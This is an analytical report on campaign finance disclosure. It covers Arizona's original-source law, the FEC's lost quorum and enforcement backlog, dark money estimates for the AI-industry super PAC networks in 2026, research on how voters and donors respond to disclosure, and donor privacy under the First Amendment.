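Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which 72 percent of voters approved in 2022, applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races, or more than $25,000 in other state and local races, during a two-year election cycle. These groups must name everyone who supplied more than $5,000 of the money, directly or through others, and every intermediary that passed on more than $5,000.

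The Act defines "original" money as an individual's personal funds or a business's income from its ordinary trade or investments. A nonprofit that lives on donations has almost no original money, so the group must trace the money to the nonprofit's own donors. A donor who gives more than $5,000 must, on request, identify anyone who supplied more than $2,500 of that money, along with any earlier transfers. Under these rules, disclosure could not have stopped at a newly formed nonprofit like Tamarack Aspen, which funded the ads supporting Thomas Massie in Kentucky.

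Before a group can spend a donor's money on campaign media, it must tell the donor that it may do so and that the donor's name may become public. The donor then has 21 days to opt out. If the donor opts out, the group can still keep the money for other work. The group can spend the money on campaign media before the 21 days end only if the donor agrees in writing.

The first report is due within five days of reaching the spending threshold, and the group's ads must name its three largest original donors. A group that hides a contribution can face a penalty of one to three times the amount.

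The definition of campaign media covers ads that praise or attack a candidate in the six months before an election, even if they never ask for a vote. It also covers ballot measures and the research and polling behind the ads, and it has no exception for online video. An ad asking viewers to call a state legislator and complain about her AI bill could therefore require disclosure of donors' names if it ran in October, whether online or elsewhere.

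There is little evidence on how well the Act has worked. The 2024 elections were the first full cycle under it, and opponents have challenged it in court. Counting the names in the filings wouldn't show how well the Act works, because donors who want to stay private may opt out or not give at all. Supporters would call either outcome a success because it keeps secret money out of campaign ads, but voters wouldn't learn those donors' names.

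A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would also require groups to keep records of transfers and report to the state once their independent spending reaches $10,000 in the year before an election. Making Our Tomorrow spent several times that amount, so the bill would have covered it. However, the money came from Meta's business, so the reports would have identified Meta as the original source, which Illinois already knew.

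### Arizona's rule applied to the AI networks

Arizona's Act doesn't cover congressional races. If a similar law did, Leading the Future might have to attribute the $10 million it had given Think Big by April 2026, from a pool of $75.1 million, to its donors in proportion to their gifts.

| Original donor | Share of the $10 million |
|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management | $6.66 million |
| Greg Brockman | $1.66 million |
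| Anna Brockman | $1.66 million |
| Perplexity (through Perplex AI) | About $13,300 |

All four would exceed the $5,000 threshold, and Ron Conway, who gave $500,000 directly, would also be listed. FEC reports already disclose all these names, so the filings would add little new information. The ads would change much more, because every Think Big ad against Alex Bores would have had to name Andreessen Horowitz's management company and the Brockmans.

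Arizona accepts a company's business income as an original source, so its list of original sources could stop at Andreessen Horowitz. Under the FEC's partnership rule, federal filings also show Marc Andreessen's and Ben Horowitz's shares of the firm's contributions.

The rule would affect the $15.4 million that Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy far more. The nonprofit's donors would have received the notice, and those who let their money go to campaign ads would have been named if their share exceeded $5,000. Small gifts couldn't plausibly account for all the money, because it would take 3,080 donors at exactly $5,000 each to reach $15.4 million, and the nonprofit's fundraising totals suggest much larger gifts. Some donors' names would probably have been on the ads for Bores before New York voted in June.

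Anthropic's name would still be missing from the list, because the company's ban on using its gifts for elections has the same effect as opting out. Its absence would support its account of where the money went, but the list wouldn't show whether Anthropic's $40 million had freed other donors' money for the ads.

Anyone else who opted out would also stay private. Because the Act is about donors, it also would not reveal the owners of a company that gave from its own business income or the firms that Lantern hired to make Think Big's ads.

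Build American AI would be the biggest remaining gap. Most of its ads for data centers and a national AI law name no candidate, party or ballot measure, so even Arizona's broad definition would not cover them. The public still would not know which donors provided most of its reserves.

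## Enforcement by the Federal Election Commission

Anyone may complain to the FEC that a campaign, super PAC or nonprofit has broken federal campaign finance law. The Campaign Legal Center has filed complaints about the vendors that Think Big and American Mission paid, and about Kentucky 4th PAC's late pre-primary report. The agency can penalize a violation only if four commissioners agree, and it had fewer than four from May 2025 through the 2026 elections.

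### How a complaint moves through the agency

A complaint must be sworn and in writing. FEC staff send a copy to the people or groups accused, who have at least 15 days to respond. Staff then rate the case by importance. They recommend dismissing minor cases and assign the others to a lawyer, who advises the commissioners on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law.

If four commissioners find reason to believe a violation occurred, staff can investigate, or start settlement talks at once if the facts are already clear. After an investigation, the commissioners can vote on whether there is "probable cause", a stricter standard. The FEC has to negotiate a fine in these cases, a process called conciliation, because it can't impose one itself. If the talks fail, it can sue in federal court, according to the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification*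 (2026).

| Step | Votes needed | How a case can end or stall | Cases there on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and response | None | It waits for a staff lawyer | 77 |
| Staff report and "reason to believe" vote | Four | Commissioners dismiss it, or fewer than four want to proceed | 215 |
| Investigation | None, once four have approved it | Staff can't prove a violation | 2 |
| Early settlement talks | Four, to approve a settlement | The accused refuses to settle | 8 |
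| "Probable cause" vote | Four | Fewer than four find probable cause | 3 |
| Lawsuit | Four | Commissioners decline to sue, or the FEC loses | Not listed |

The FEC's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026) lists 307 pending cases, including two that it doesn't assign to a step. Seventy percent of the cases were waiting for a staff report or the commissioners' first vote. Staff had finished reports in 155 cases, and the oldest of those complaints reached the agency in August 2022.

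The FEC has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty. That period generally keeps running while a complaint is pending, so a case can expire without anyone deciding to drop it. Outsiders usually can't tell which cases are at risk of expiring, because the FEC keeps its files confidential until a case closes and blacks out the names in its quarterly reports.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

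The FEC had six commissioners at the start of 2025. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how it lost four of them. Sean Cooksey resigned in January to work for Vice President JD Vance. President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub at the end of that month, and she called the dismissal illegal. Allen Dickerson's resignation took effect on April 30 and ended the quorum. Trey Trainor left in October, and the two remaining commissioners, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, are both Democrats.

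The agency had lost its quorum three times before, once in 2008 and twice between 2019 and 2020, but never for more than about nine months.

The FEC's pending cases doubled in a year, reaching 307 at the end of June 2026. There had been 154 a year earlier, according to the agency's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2025* (2025). In the nine months to the end of June 2026, the agency received 119 new cases and closed none. FEC staff had counted 350 cases in May 2020, according to AllSides' *Federal Election Commission Regains Powers with New Member* (2020), although Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* called 307 an all-time record.

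The five-year time limit is a bigger worry than the number of cases. At the end of June 2026, the FEC listed 95 cases, almost a third of the total, as close to that limit, up from 46 nine months earlier.

The FEC also assessed no fines in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and had no power to assess any in the last three. Its fiscal 2025 penalties were $1.65 million, half the fiscal 2022 total, according to its enforcement statistics (FEC, 2026). Even the routine fines for late and missing reports stopped, because they also depend on the commissioners' votes.

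Much of the agency's other work continued. Staff published campaign finance reports, usually within minutes of electronic filing, so voters could look up Leading the Future's donors as easily as before. Staff also wrote to committees about errors such as missing data or excessive contributions. They still accepted complaints and prepared recommendations, according to *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026). But a committee that ignored a letter about an error faced no immediate penalty, and a group unsure about a rule couldn't get a binding answer.

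Former commissioners disagree about how much the lapse encouraged lawbreaking. Weintraub said it "makes following the law optional", according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. Brad Smith, a Republican former chair, told NOTUS that no decent lawyer would advise a client to break the law because the FEC had no quorum. The agency can seek penalties for a 2026 violation until 2031, which supports Smith's view, but a super PAC created for one election may have spent all its money and closed by then.

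In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the commission. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on both on the evening of December 7, as part of a package of more than 100 nominees. Their confirmation appeared likely (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

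### Why four commissioners may not be enough

With Stow and Woodson, the FEC would have two Democrats and two Republicans. Every finding, settlement and lawsuit would need all four votes, so any one commissioner could block it. Broussard told NOTUS that the members would have to do "additional work" to reach agreement.

A single resignation would also end the quorum. The Senate restored the quorum in May 2020 by confirming Trainor, but the agency lost it again in early July. A replacement could be harder to confirm in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and can block Trump's nominees.

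The FEC opened 31 investigations in fiscal 2019, even though it had only four members for most of that year, according to its *Status of Enforcement 4th Qtr 2025* (2025). It opened 26 in the next six years combined, and none in fiscal 2025, although it had a quorum for the first seven months of that year. The commissioners' views seem to matter more than their number. Investigations are an incomplete measure of enforcement because the agency can settle a case without one. It began 27 settlement negotiations in fiscal 2025.

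The FEC's enforcement statistics don't count split votes. The closest figure is Weintraub's count of 43 cases in which Republican commissioners explained why they had opposed advice from the agency's lawyers to enforce the law.

The statistics also don't separate dark money complaints from the rest, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The FEC dismissed CREW's complaint about the conservative nonprofit Crossroads GPS. CREW also complained about two super PACs that channeled almost $6.4 million into helping Eric Greitens win the 2016 race for governor of Missouri. CREW sued over the FEC's failure to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Urged to Enforce Campaign Finance Law as Regulator Idles*. The FEC also took no action on a complaint about Iowa Values, a nonprofit that supported Senator Joni Ernst. The agency lacked a quorum for much of the time that complaint was pending,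 so the case is better evidence of delay than of deadlock.

Most complaints that get a decision do not lead to a penalty. From fiscal 2021 through 2025, the FEC closed 835 full enforcement cases and reached conciliation agreements in 144 of them, about one in six. In fiscal 2025, the average penalty in those agreements was $41,820. That is about 0.4 percent of the $10.65 million in payments covered by the complaint against Think Big and American Mission, although the law allows a penalty as large as the sum involved.

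The other 691 cases did not necessarily deserve a penalty. Many complaints are weak or trivial, and the FEC dismissed 68 cases as low priority in fiscal 2025 alone.

Defenders of the agency can also point to its routine work. In the same five years, the FEC closed 1,022 cases about late or missing reports and handled 219 simpler disputes through a program that favors remedies such as staff training. These made up 60 percent of everything it closed, and the commissioners evidently agreed on most of them.

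The four-vote requirement is also meant to prevent partisan enforcement. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, so neither party can ordinarily punish its opponents alone. This protects both AI networks. A Republican president who disliked Public First Action, or a Democratic one who disliked Leading the Future, couldn't use the FEC against it without support from outside the president's party.

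But the disagreements don't always follow party interests. Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center told Connecticut Public (2020) that Democratic commissioners had usually tried to enforce the law against both parties, while Republican commissioners had generally opposed enforcement against either. Noti is not a neutral observer, since his organization files many of these complaints. Cooksey, one of the Republicans who opposed action over the 2020 Trump campaign's vendor payments, told NOTUS that he rejects the "biased premise" that more regulation of political speech is good.

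If commissioners split mainly over how far the law should reach, the four-vote rule prevents partisan prosecutions but also lets those who favor a narrow reading block even-handed enforcement. Noti expected deadlocks "in all but the most trivial of cases", which is compatible with the defense that most cases are routine. A late report from a small campaign is likely to get four votes, but a new question about hidden donors or shell vendors may not.

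### Suing the FEC or the spender

Congress anticipated that the commissioners might fail to act, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Steps Up to Promote Enforcement of Federal Campaign Finance Law*. If the FEC dismisses a complaint or doesn't act on it within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency. A judge who finds the dismissal or delay unlawful can order the FEC to correct it within 30 days. If the agency doesn't, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly.

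The Campaign Legal Center used this procedure in a case involving Iowa Values. In October 2020, Judge Royce Lamberth issued a default judgment against the FEC, which hadn't defended itself. He told the FEC to act by January 12 or let the center sue Iowa Values, The Fulcrum reported.

The lack of a quorum can help someone who sues the FEC over delay, because the agency needs commissioners' votes to defend itself in most cases. In January 2026 it responded to one lawsuit by filing a "Notice of Lack of Quorum", according to the FEC's *Week of January 26* (2026).

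Some commissioners had earlier produced a similar result deliberately. After a vote to investigate failed, they declined to close the case or to authorize the FEC's lawyers to defend the delay, which gave the complainant a chance to win by default. This strategy, informally called "Project Ripcord", ended when the commission's membership changed.

Once the FEC has a quorum, it can make these lawsuits much harder to win by citing prosecutorial discretion when it dismisses a complaint. The D.C. Circuit's precedents shield such dismissals, as in the Trump vendor case, and the complainant can't sue the spender unless a court rules the dismissal unlawful. A complaint could therefore have a better chance in court while the FEC lacks a quorum than after it regains one. A ruling in *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* could change this.

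A direct lawsuit can help disclosure because the plaintiff can demand contracts, emails and bank records, and doesn't need any commissioner's permission to continue. Tom Moore, a former FEC staff member, told NOTUS that the procedure "exists precisely for moments like this one." But the plaintiff has to pay for the case and show that the violation injured it, for example by depriving it of information that the law makes public. Lee Goodman, a Republican former FEC chair, told NOTUS that the extra lawsuits were "the greatest downside" of having no quorum.

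The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and willful violations, and Garrett notes that the FEC's loss of a quorum doesn't affect this power. But criminal law is poorly suited to enforcing disputed disclosure rules. Prosecutors would have to prove that the people behind a shell vendor knew they were breaking the law, which is harder to prove because three FEC commissioners publicly defended a similar arrangement in the Trump case. The Justice Department also answers to the president, so a prosecution doesn't need the bipartisan vote that the FEC requires.

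### When the FEC could decide the AI vendor complaint

The 120 days for the Campaign Legal Center's May 5 complaint against Think Big and American Mission ended on September 2, 2026, so the center has since been free to sue the FEC over the delay.

If the complaint stays with the agency, a staff report could be ready early in 2027. In fiscal 2026, staff started work on a case an average of 56 days after the last response and finished the report an average of 175 days later.

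The commissioners will probably take longer. The average time from receiving a case to closing it ranged from 502 days in fiscal 2025 to 852 in fiscal 2021. At that pace, counting from May 5, the case would close between September 2027 and September 2028. The earlier date looks optimistic because the averages include quick dismissals, and because the longest delays, in fiscal 2021 and 2022, came after the previous loss of a quorum. The Campaign Legal Center filed the Trump vendor complaint during that lapse, in July 2020, and the commissioners split on it about 21 months later. At the same pace, they would vote on the AI vendor complaint in February 2028.

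The vote could come later if the commissioners first take up cases that are about to expire. The earliest payments in the AI vendor complaint date from December 2025, so the deadline for seeking penalties over them is December 2030. A decision in 2028 seems most likely, possibly after that year's elections. Of the four people who would vote, only Broussard took part in the Trump decision, and she favored going ahead.

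An investigation would take much longer than a dismissal. Average investigation times ranged from 437 to 932 days in fiscal 2020 through 2025, so at those rates one that began in February 2028 would end between the spring of 2029 and September 2030. Early settlement talks took at least another 111 days on average. At the slower pace, the FEC would still be negotiating in December 2030, when the first payments reach the five-year limit.

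## Studies of how much is hidden and what disclosure changes

How much the weak enforcement of disclosure rules matters depends on how much money is hidden and what people would do if they knew who gave it. Researchers estimate the amount by adding up hidden money that leaves some public trace. Most of what they know about the effects of naming donors comes from experiments in which they show people an ad and tell only some of them who paid for it.

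### The Brennan Center's count for 2024

Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, estimated that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors put at least $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections, up from the previous record of $1 billion in 2020. She made the estimate for the Brennan Center, which favors stronger disclosure laws. She puts the total since *Citizens United* in 2010 at $4.3 billion or more.

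| Part of the 2024 total | Amount | Share | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to super PACs | $1.3 billion | 68% | Super PACs' FEC reports |
| Online ads | $315 million | 17% | Meta, Google, Snapchat and X |
| Television ads about federal candidates | $242 million | 13% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Spending that nonprofits reported to the FEC | $43 million | 2% | FEC reports |

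The television figure depends on which sponsors are counted as hiding their donors. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* (2025) classifies each outside group by both its legal form and how much it discloses about its contributors.

The same ad can appear in both the advertising data and an FEC report. To avoid counting it twice, Massoglia compared each group's total spending on television and online ads with the spending it reported to the FEC, and counted only the larger figure. If a nonprofit ran $5 million in ads and reported $2 million to the FEC, she would count $5 million. But if the $2 million had paid for mail instead of those ads, the true total would be $7 million, so the method tends to undercount.

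The count also leaves out ads on streaming services, some local television, radio ads not reported to the FEC, and websites that publish no data on political ads. It excludes payments to influencers too, which may be a large omission. More than a quarter of online content creators said someone had approached them about promoting political content in 2024, according to Petry (2026) in *Money in Politics Roundup*.

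The online part of the total could overstate election spending. The television figure covers ads about federal candidates, but the online figure relies on each platform's own definition of a political ad, so it may include issue ads that had little to do with an election, like many of Build American AI's. Without any online ads, the total would still be almost $1.6 billion.

More than two-thirds of the money went through super PACs, as Public First Action's election money did in 2026. Before super PACs became the usual route, nonprofits bought more of their own ads. The direct spending they reported to the FEC peaked at about $309 million in 2012 and fell below $25 million in 2022. The money had mostly moved to a different part of the FEC's records, but some people cited the decline as evidence that worries about dark money were overblown, according to the Brennan Center's *Dark Money from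 Shadow Parties Is Booming in Congressional Elections* (2024).

Democrats benefited from about $1.2 billion in dark money in 2024, and Republicans from about $664 million. One nonprofit, Future Forward USA Action, supplied $304 million of the Democratic total.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. Truthout's *Dark Money Donations for 2024 Are Outpacing All Prior Election Cycles* reports that the research group OpenSecrets found roughly $660 million in contributions from unknown sources in 2020. The $1 billion record for that year also includes ads. Partway through the 2024 campaign, OpenSecrets had tracked more than $2.8 billion in dark money. The Brennan Center's totals imply only $2.4 billion before that campaign, so the two groups must define dark money somewhat differently.

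A second $1.9 billion figure for 2024 is easy to confuse with the first. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) covers spending on all political ads on the same four companies' platforms, including ads from candidates and parties, which name their donors. Dark money groups bought about a sixth of the ads.

### Dark money in the 2026 elections

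The New York Times had counted $1 billion in dark money for the 2026 elections by the end of August, according to *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* (Waldman, 2026). Legum (2026) calculated from FEC data, in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, that the total had reached $1.4 billion by the last reports before the vote. That was more than six times the amount at the same point in 2018.

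Legum's figure combines nonprofits' gifts to super PACs with the nonprofits' own reported election spending. It omits ads that don't urge a vote if they ran online or by mail, or if they ran on television or radio more than 60 days before the election. The closest equivalent in Massoglia's data is about $1.34 billion for the whole 2024 campaign. Hidden money in a midterm year had therefore passed the level of a presidential year before the final weeks of the campaign.

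Those weeks probably added a lot. New nonprofits often write seven- or eight-figure checks just before an election, and other groups wait until after October 14 to start spending visibly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026).

Legum found that campaigns, parties and outside groups had spent $13.4 billion by then, so the $1.4 billion was about a tenth of the total. The share can be much higher in a single race. Petry calculated that groups with undisclosed donors supplied 36 percent of the $49.4 million in funding for the super PACs supporting three Senate candidates in Texas.

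### How much of the AI money can be traced

The same calculation is possible for the two AI networks' super PACs. The figures below cover gifts through September for Leading the Future's network and through the last reports before the election for Public First's. They exclude transfers between super PACs to avoid counting the same money twice.

| Network | From named donors | From a nonprofit with unnamed donors | Named share |
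|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.9 million | None reported | 100% |
| Public First | At least $3.4 million | $24.3 million | About 12% |
| Both | $79.3 million | $24.3 million | About 77% |

The Public First super PAC must have received at least $3.4 million from outside the network to cover its payments. The network's other two super PACs also took some gifts from named individuals, but judging by their spending, those gifts were probably not large.

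The traceable share is lower for money spent on ads. According to *AI & data centers* from PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles FEC filings, Think Big and American Mission had spent $36.0 million by November 11, while Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values had spent $26.8 million. If 12 percent of the $26.8 million came from named donors, about 63 percent of the combined spending is traceable. The share is lower because Leading the Future, whose donors are public, left more than $20 million unspent. Neither calculation includes the network's late super PAC, Building the Future, which had until December 3 to name its first donors.

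By this measure, about 37 percent of the ad money was dark, almost the same share as in the Texas Senate race. Nearly all of the dark money was on the side that wants stronger safeguards.

That changes once the nonprofits' other money is included. The largest uncertainty is Build American AI, on the industry's side. The low estimate below starts with the $50 million the group said it had in August and subtracts the $9 million that could have come from Leading the Future's named donors. The high estimate uses the roughly $64 million gap between what the whole network said it had raised by April and what its super PACs had reported.

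The low estimate for Public First Action assumes that the group's announced $80 million included both of Anthropic's $20 million gifts, and the high estimate assumes that it included only the first.

| Money raised | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Named donors to both networks' super PACs | $79.3 million | $79.3 million |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
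| Public First Action's unnamed donors: passed to its super PACs | $24.3 million | $24.3 million |
| Public First Action's unnamed donors: the rest | $15.7 million | $35.7 million |
| Build American AI's unnamed donors | $41.0 million | $64.0 million |
| Total | $200.3 million | $243.3 million |
| Share from unnamed donors | 40% | 51% |

Between $81 million and $124 million therefore seems to have come from donors the public can't identify. FEC reports name the source of 33 to 40 percent of the total. Another 16 to 20 percent came from Anthropic, which the public knows only because the company chose to announce its gifts.

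These estimates cover money raised, not money spent on politics, and most of the nonprofit figures come from the groups' own announcements. If those announcements included pledges that donors never paid, the hidden amount could be below the low estimate. It would be higher if Build American AI had already spent a lot by August.

Some transfers also fall outside the table's categories. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in California. Nearly all of the Public First super PAC's disclosed payments went to its two affiliates, so the money probably came from the nonprofit. If so, more of the nonprofit's money went into elections than the table shows, but the total stays the same.

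Nobody can make a useful estimate for Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million and may have spent almost none of it. Guardrails Alliance, a newer safety group backed by tech workers, raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4), according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Without knowing how much went to each, nobody can say what share came from donors the group must name.

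### How voters respond to donors' names

In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler showed people attack ads and varied who appeared to have paid for them. An ad from an unknown group did more damage to its target than one from the opposing candidate. When participants learned about the group's donors, its ad did about as much damage as the candidate's.

Dowling and Wichowsky similarly found in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) that people were less receptive to an outside group's attack after learning who had funded it. In a later experiment, *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), they found that a candidate faces less backlash when a group makes the attack for her, probably because many voters don't connect the group's ad with the candidate it helps.

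Some voters also respond to secrecy itself. In Abby Wood's survey experiments for *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2022), people favored candidates who were open about their money over those who were not. A notice that most of Jobs and Democracy's money came from unnamed donors might therefore hurt the candidates the group supports.

The best real-world evidence that knowing a funder's identity can help people vote comes from a 1988 California election with five complicated ballot measures on insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters leaving the polls. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had studied the details. They could use the industry's position as a guide because they knew roughly what insurers wanted.

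Disclosure may add little when people already have other information. In *Information at the Margin*, Primo (2013) gave participants news stories and campaign material about a ballot issue. Adding campaign finance information taught them almost nothing more about which groups supported or opposed the measure.

The AI industry's name seems likely to matter to voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. An ad that named OpenAI's president as a funder would probably have been less appealing.

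The experiments may still overstate how much FEC reports affected viewers in 2026. Participants received the donor information with the ad and gave their opinions soon afterward. A viewer in New York saw only the name "Think Big" and would have had to look up the donors or come across a news story about them. The largest donor's name in the filings, A16Z Capital Management, would also mean little to most people. The effect of disclosure therefore depended heavily on reporters, who identified that donor as Andreessen Horowitz and explained what the firm wanted.

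The shortcut that Lupia studied also works less well when one industry funds both sides. A voter who heard that "AI money" was behind the attacks on Alex Bores could have heard the same about the ads supporting him. To use the shortcut, she would have needed to know that Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future wanted different laws.

The election results can't show whether the names changed votes. Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, and Gage warns that the effects of money are hard to separate from that wave. Public First's results support the warning, since the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans it backed lost. If voters had mainly reacted to who funded the ads, candidates with the same funder should have done about equally well regardless of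 party.

### Whether publicity discourages donors

Disclosure seems to discourage few donors on average. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) compared contributions in state elections from 2000 to 2008 as some states made donors' names easier to find. It estimated that greater visibility led fewer than one donor per candidate to stop giving. Small donors and people with unusual political views were no more likely than others to stop.

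Disclosure appears to deter some people more than others. In a survey experiment reported in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, La Raja (2014) asked people whether they would contribute, and reminded some of them that their details would become public. The reminder reduced small contributions, particularly among people whose friends and neighbors held different views.

Publicity can also encourage giving. In *Partisan Interactions* (2017), Perez-Truglia and Cruces mailed letters to about 92,000 past contributors and varied how visible each recipient's donations would seem to neighbors. Greater visibility raised contributions from supporters of the more popular party in their area and reduced contributions from supporters of the other party.

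These studies mostly concern ordinary donors, and their averages are less informative about AI money because so few people gave most of it. When Greg Brockman dropped his second $25 million after OpenAI staff revolted, the Leading the Future network lost the equivalent of a third of what its super PACs had raised from outside donors. His case resembles La Raja's finding on a much larger scale, because he faced objections from people he worked with every day.

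FEC filings probably account for only part of the backlash. News reports had connected Brockman with Leading the Future from its launch, and Hashim and Irwin say their publication's reporting contributed to the backlash. The filings confirmed the amount and kept the subject in the news. Public First Action's unnamed donors were unlikely to face the same pressure from colleagues who didn't know they had given.

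Leading the Future's visible fundraising also brought in money for its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates on AI after seeing how much the group had raised and whom it was supporting. He worried that politicians would be afraid to speak about AI. Curi reported an analysis that put spending by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October, but she doesn't estimate how much of it was a response to the other side.

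Disclosure may also hurt a company by lowering its share price. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, used an accidental leak of corporate donors to a Republican governors' group to study how investors respond when hidden giving becomes public. That method can't measure harm to Leading the Future's largest donors, because Andreessen Horowitz has no publicly traded shares and the Brockmans gave their own money.

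### Charitable gifts as political influence

Campaign finance reports also leave out gifts to charities, which can serve a political purpose. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues compared grants from large American companies' foundations with the interests of members of Congress. Foundations gave more to charities in a member's district when the member joined a committee that mattered to the company. They also favored charities with a politician on the board.

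"Tax-Exempt Lobbying," a 2020 paper, estimates that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be about 2.5 times the companies' annual PAC contributions and 35 percent of what they spent on federal lobbying. The estimate comes from patterns across many grants, so it can't show that any particular gift was political.

A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021) by Bertrand and colleagues, found that after receiving a company's money, a charity was more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule that the company was also commenting on, and that their comments used similar language. A regulator could easily mistake the charity's comment for independent support.

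AI policy is open to this kind of influence because companies and philanthropies fund many of the organizations that advise on it. Curi reports that AI safety groups have for years received substantial funding from sources including Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is not a company's foundation, and a donor may fund groups that already share its views. Still, researchers could compare AI companies' grants with the comments that recipients send to federal agencies, as Bertrand and colleagues did for other industries.

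### What reporters, rivals and regulators do with the names

Few voters read FEC filings, but many other people use them. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a program that collects new filings every six hours and groups donors by employer. This lets Transformer's journalists notice a large gift from an OpenAI or Anthropic employee soon after a committee reports it.

Claims about who funds these groups often become less accurate as they spread. Petry calls Think Big "funded by OpenAI", although OpenAI is not among the listed donors. The activist campaign behind QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* goes further, describing Leading the Future as a super PAC built by ChatGPT and Palantir. The connection to Palantir is through its co-founder Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave $250,000, or about 0.3 percent of the network's disclosed gifts.

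Totals can also be wrong even when filings are complete. Gage reports that the industry's side spent $27.9 million and that groups favoring stronger rules spent $44.4 million. But the $27.9 million matches PaidForPolitics's figure for spending in support of candidates, so it seems to omit the $8.2 million spent against Bores. Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million for the network in mid-October, including spending against Bores. Adding the $8.2 million to Gage's figure would reduce the lead of the groups favoring stronger rules from 59 percent to about 23 percent.

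Rivals have made more direct use of disclosure. QuitGPT's coalition of more than 50 organizations asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future's money. As a super PAC, Leading the Future can't give to candidates, and they can't stop it from buying ads, so the pledge mainly serves to make its support embarrassing. This works only because people know who funds the group. No one could organize the same campaign against Public First Action's unnamed donors, although Anthropic, a known donor, is an obvious target.

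Hashim and Irwin reported that Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Guardrails Alliance could identify those candidates from the rapid notices of ad spending, without knowing any donor's name.

Politicians learn from the filings how much money might be used against them. According to Waldman, political consultants warned Democratic candidates in September that speaking out for AI regulation could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. A public report of a large bank balance makes that threat more believable, so disclosure can help a super PAC intimidate politicians while also helping voters judge the ads.

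Regulators also need donors' names to check whether a gift came from a banned source, such as a foreign national or a federal contractor. Leading the Future had to report the gift that Perplexity made through a separate company, so reporters could ask whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. When Public First Action gives to a super PAC, reporters and rivals cannot check the nonprofit's own donors, so they have little chance of spotting a banned source and complaining to the FEC.

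## Donor privacy and the First Amendment

Reporters, rivals and regulators can use a disclosed donor's name, but so can people who want to punish the donor. Opponents of wider disclosure argue that people will stop supporting unpopular causes if strangers can look them up, and that the First Amendment protects donors from that exposure.

### The case for private giving

In the 1950s, Alabama's attorney general tried to drive the NAACP, a civil rights organization, out of the state and demanded its membership lists. Members had lost jobs and received threats after their names became public. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could keep its lists private. The Court found that exposure would discourage people from joining and that Alabama had not given a sufficient reason for it.

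The Court has protected anonymous writing too. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles ban on unsigned handbills, noting that the Federalist Papers had appeared under a false name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax.

The historical evidence is mixed. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre*, called state laws against anonymous campaign material widespread and long-established. Arizona Supreme Court justices had a similar argument in *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), a challenge to the state's original-source law. The dissenters pointed out that a national women's suffrage association had used anonymous donations to support Arizona's 1912 suffrage measure. The majority replied that Arizonans saw only a gift from a well-known organization.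 Voters see roughly the same thing when Public First Action funds a super PAC.

Modern defenders of donor privacy include the Institute for Free Speech (2024), which filed briefs against Arizona's law in state and federal court. Their main concern is retaliation against donors. In 2008, a California theater director gave $1,000 to the campaign to ban same-sex marriage. Opponents found the gift in public records, and he resigned under pressure. Justice Clarence Thomas later cited his case, along with threats and vandalism against other donors.

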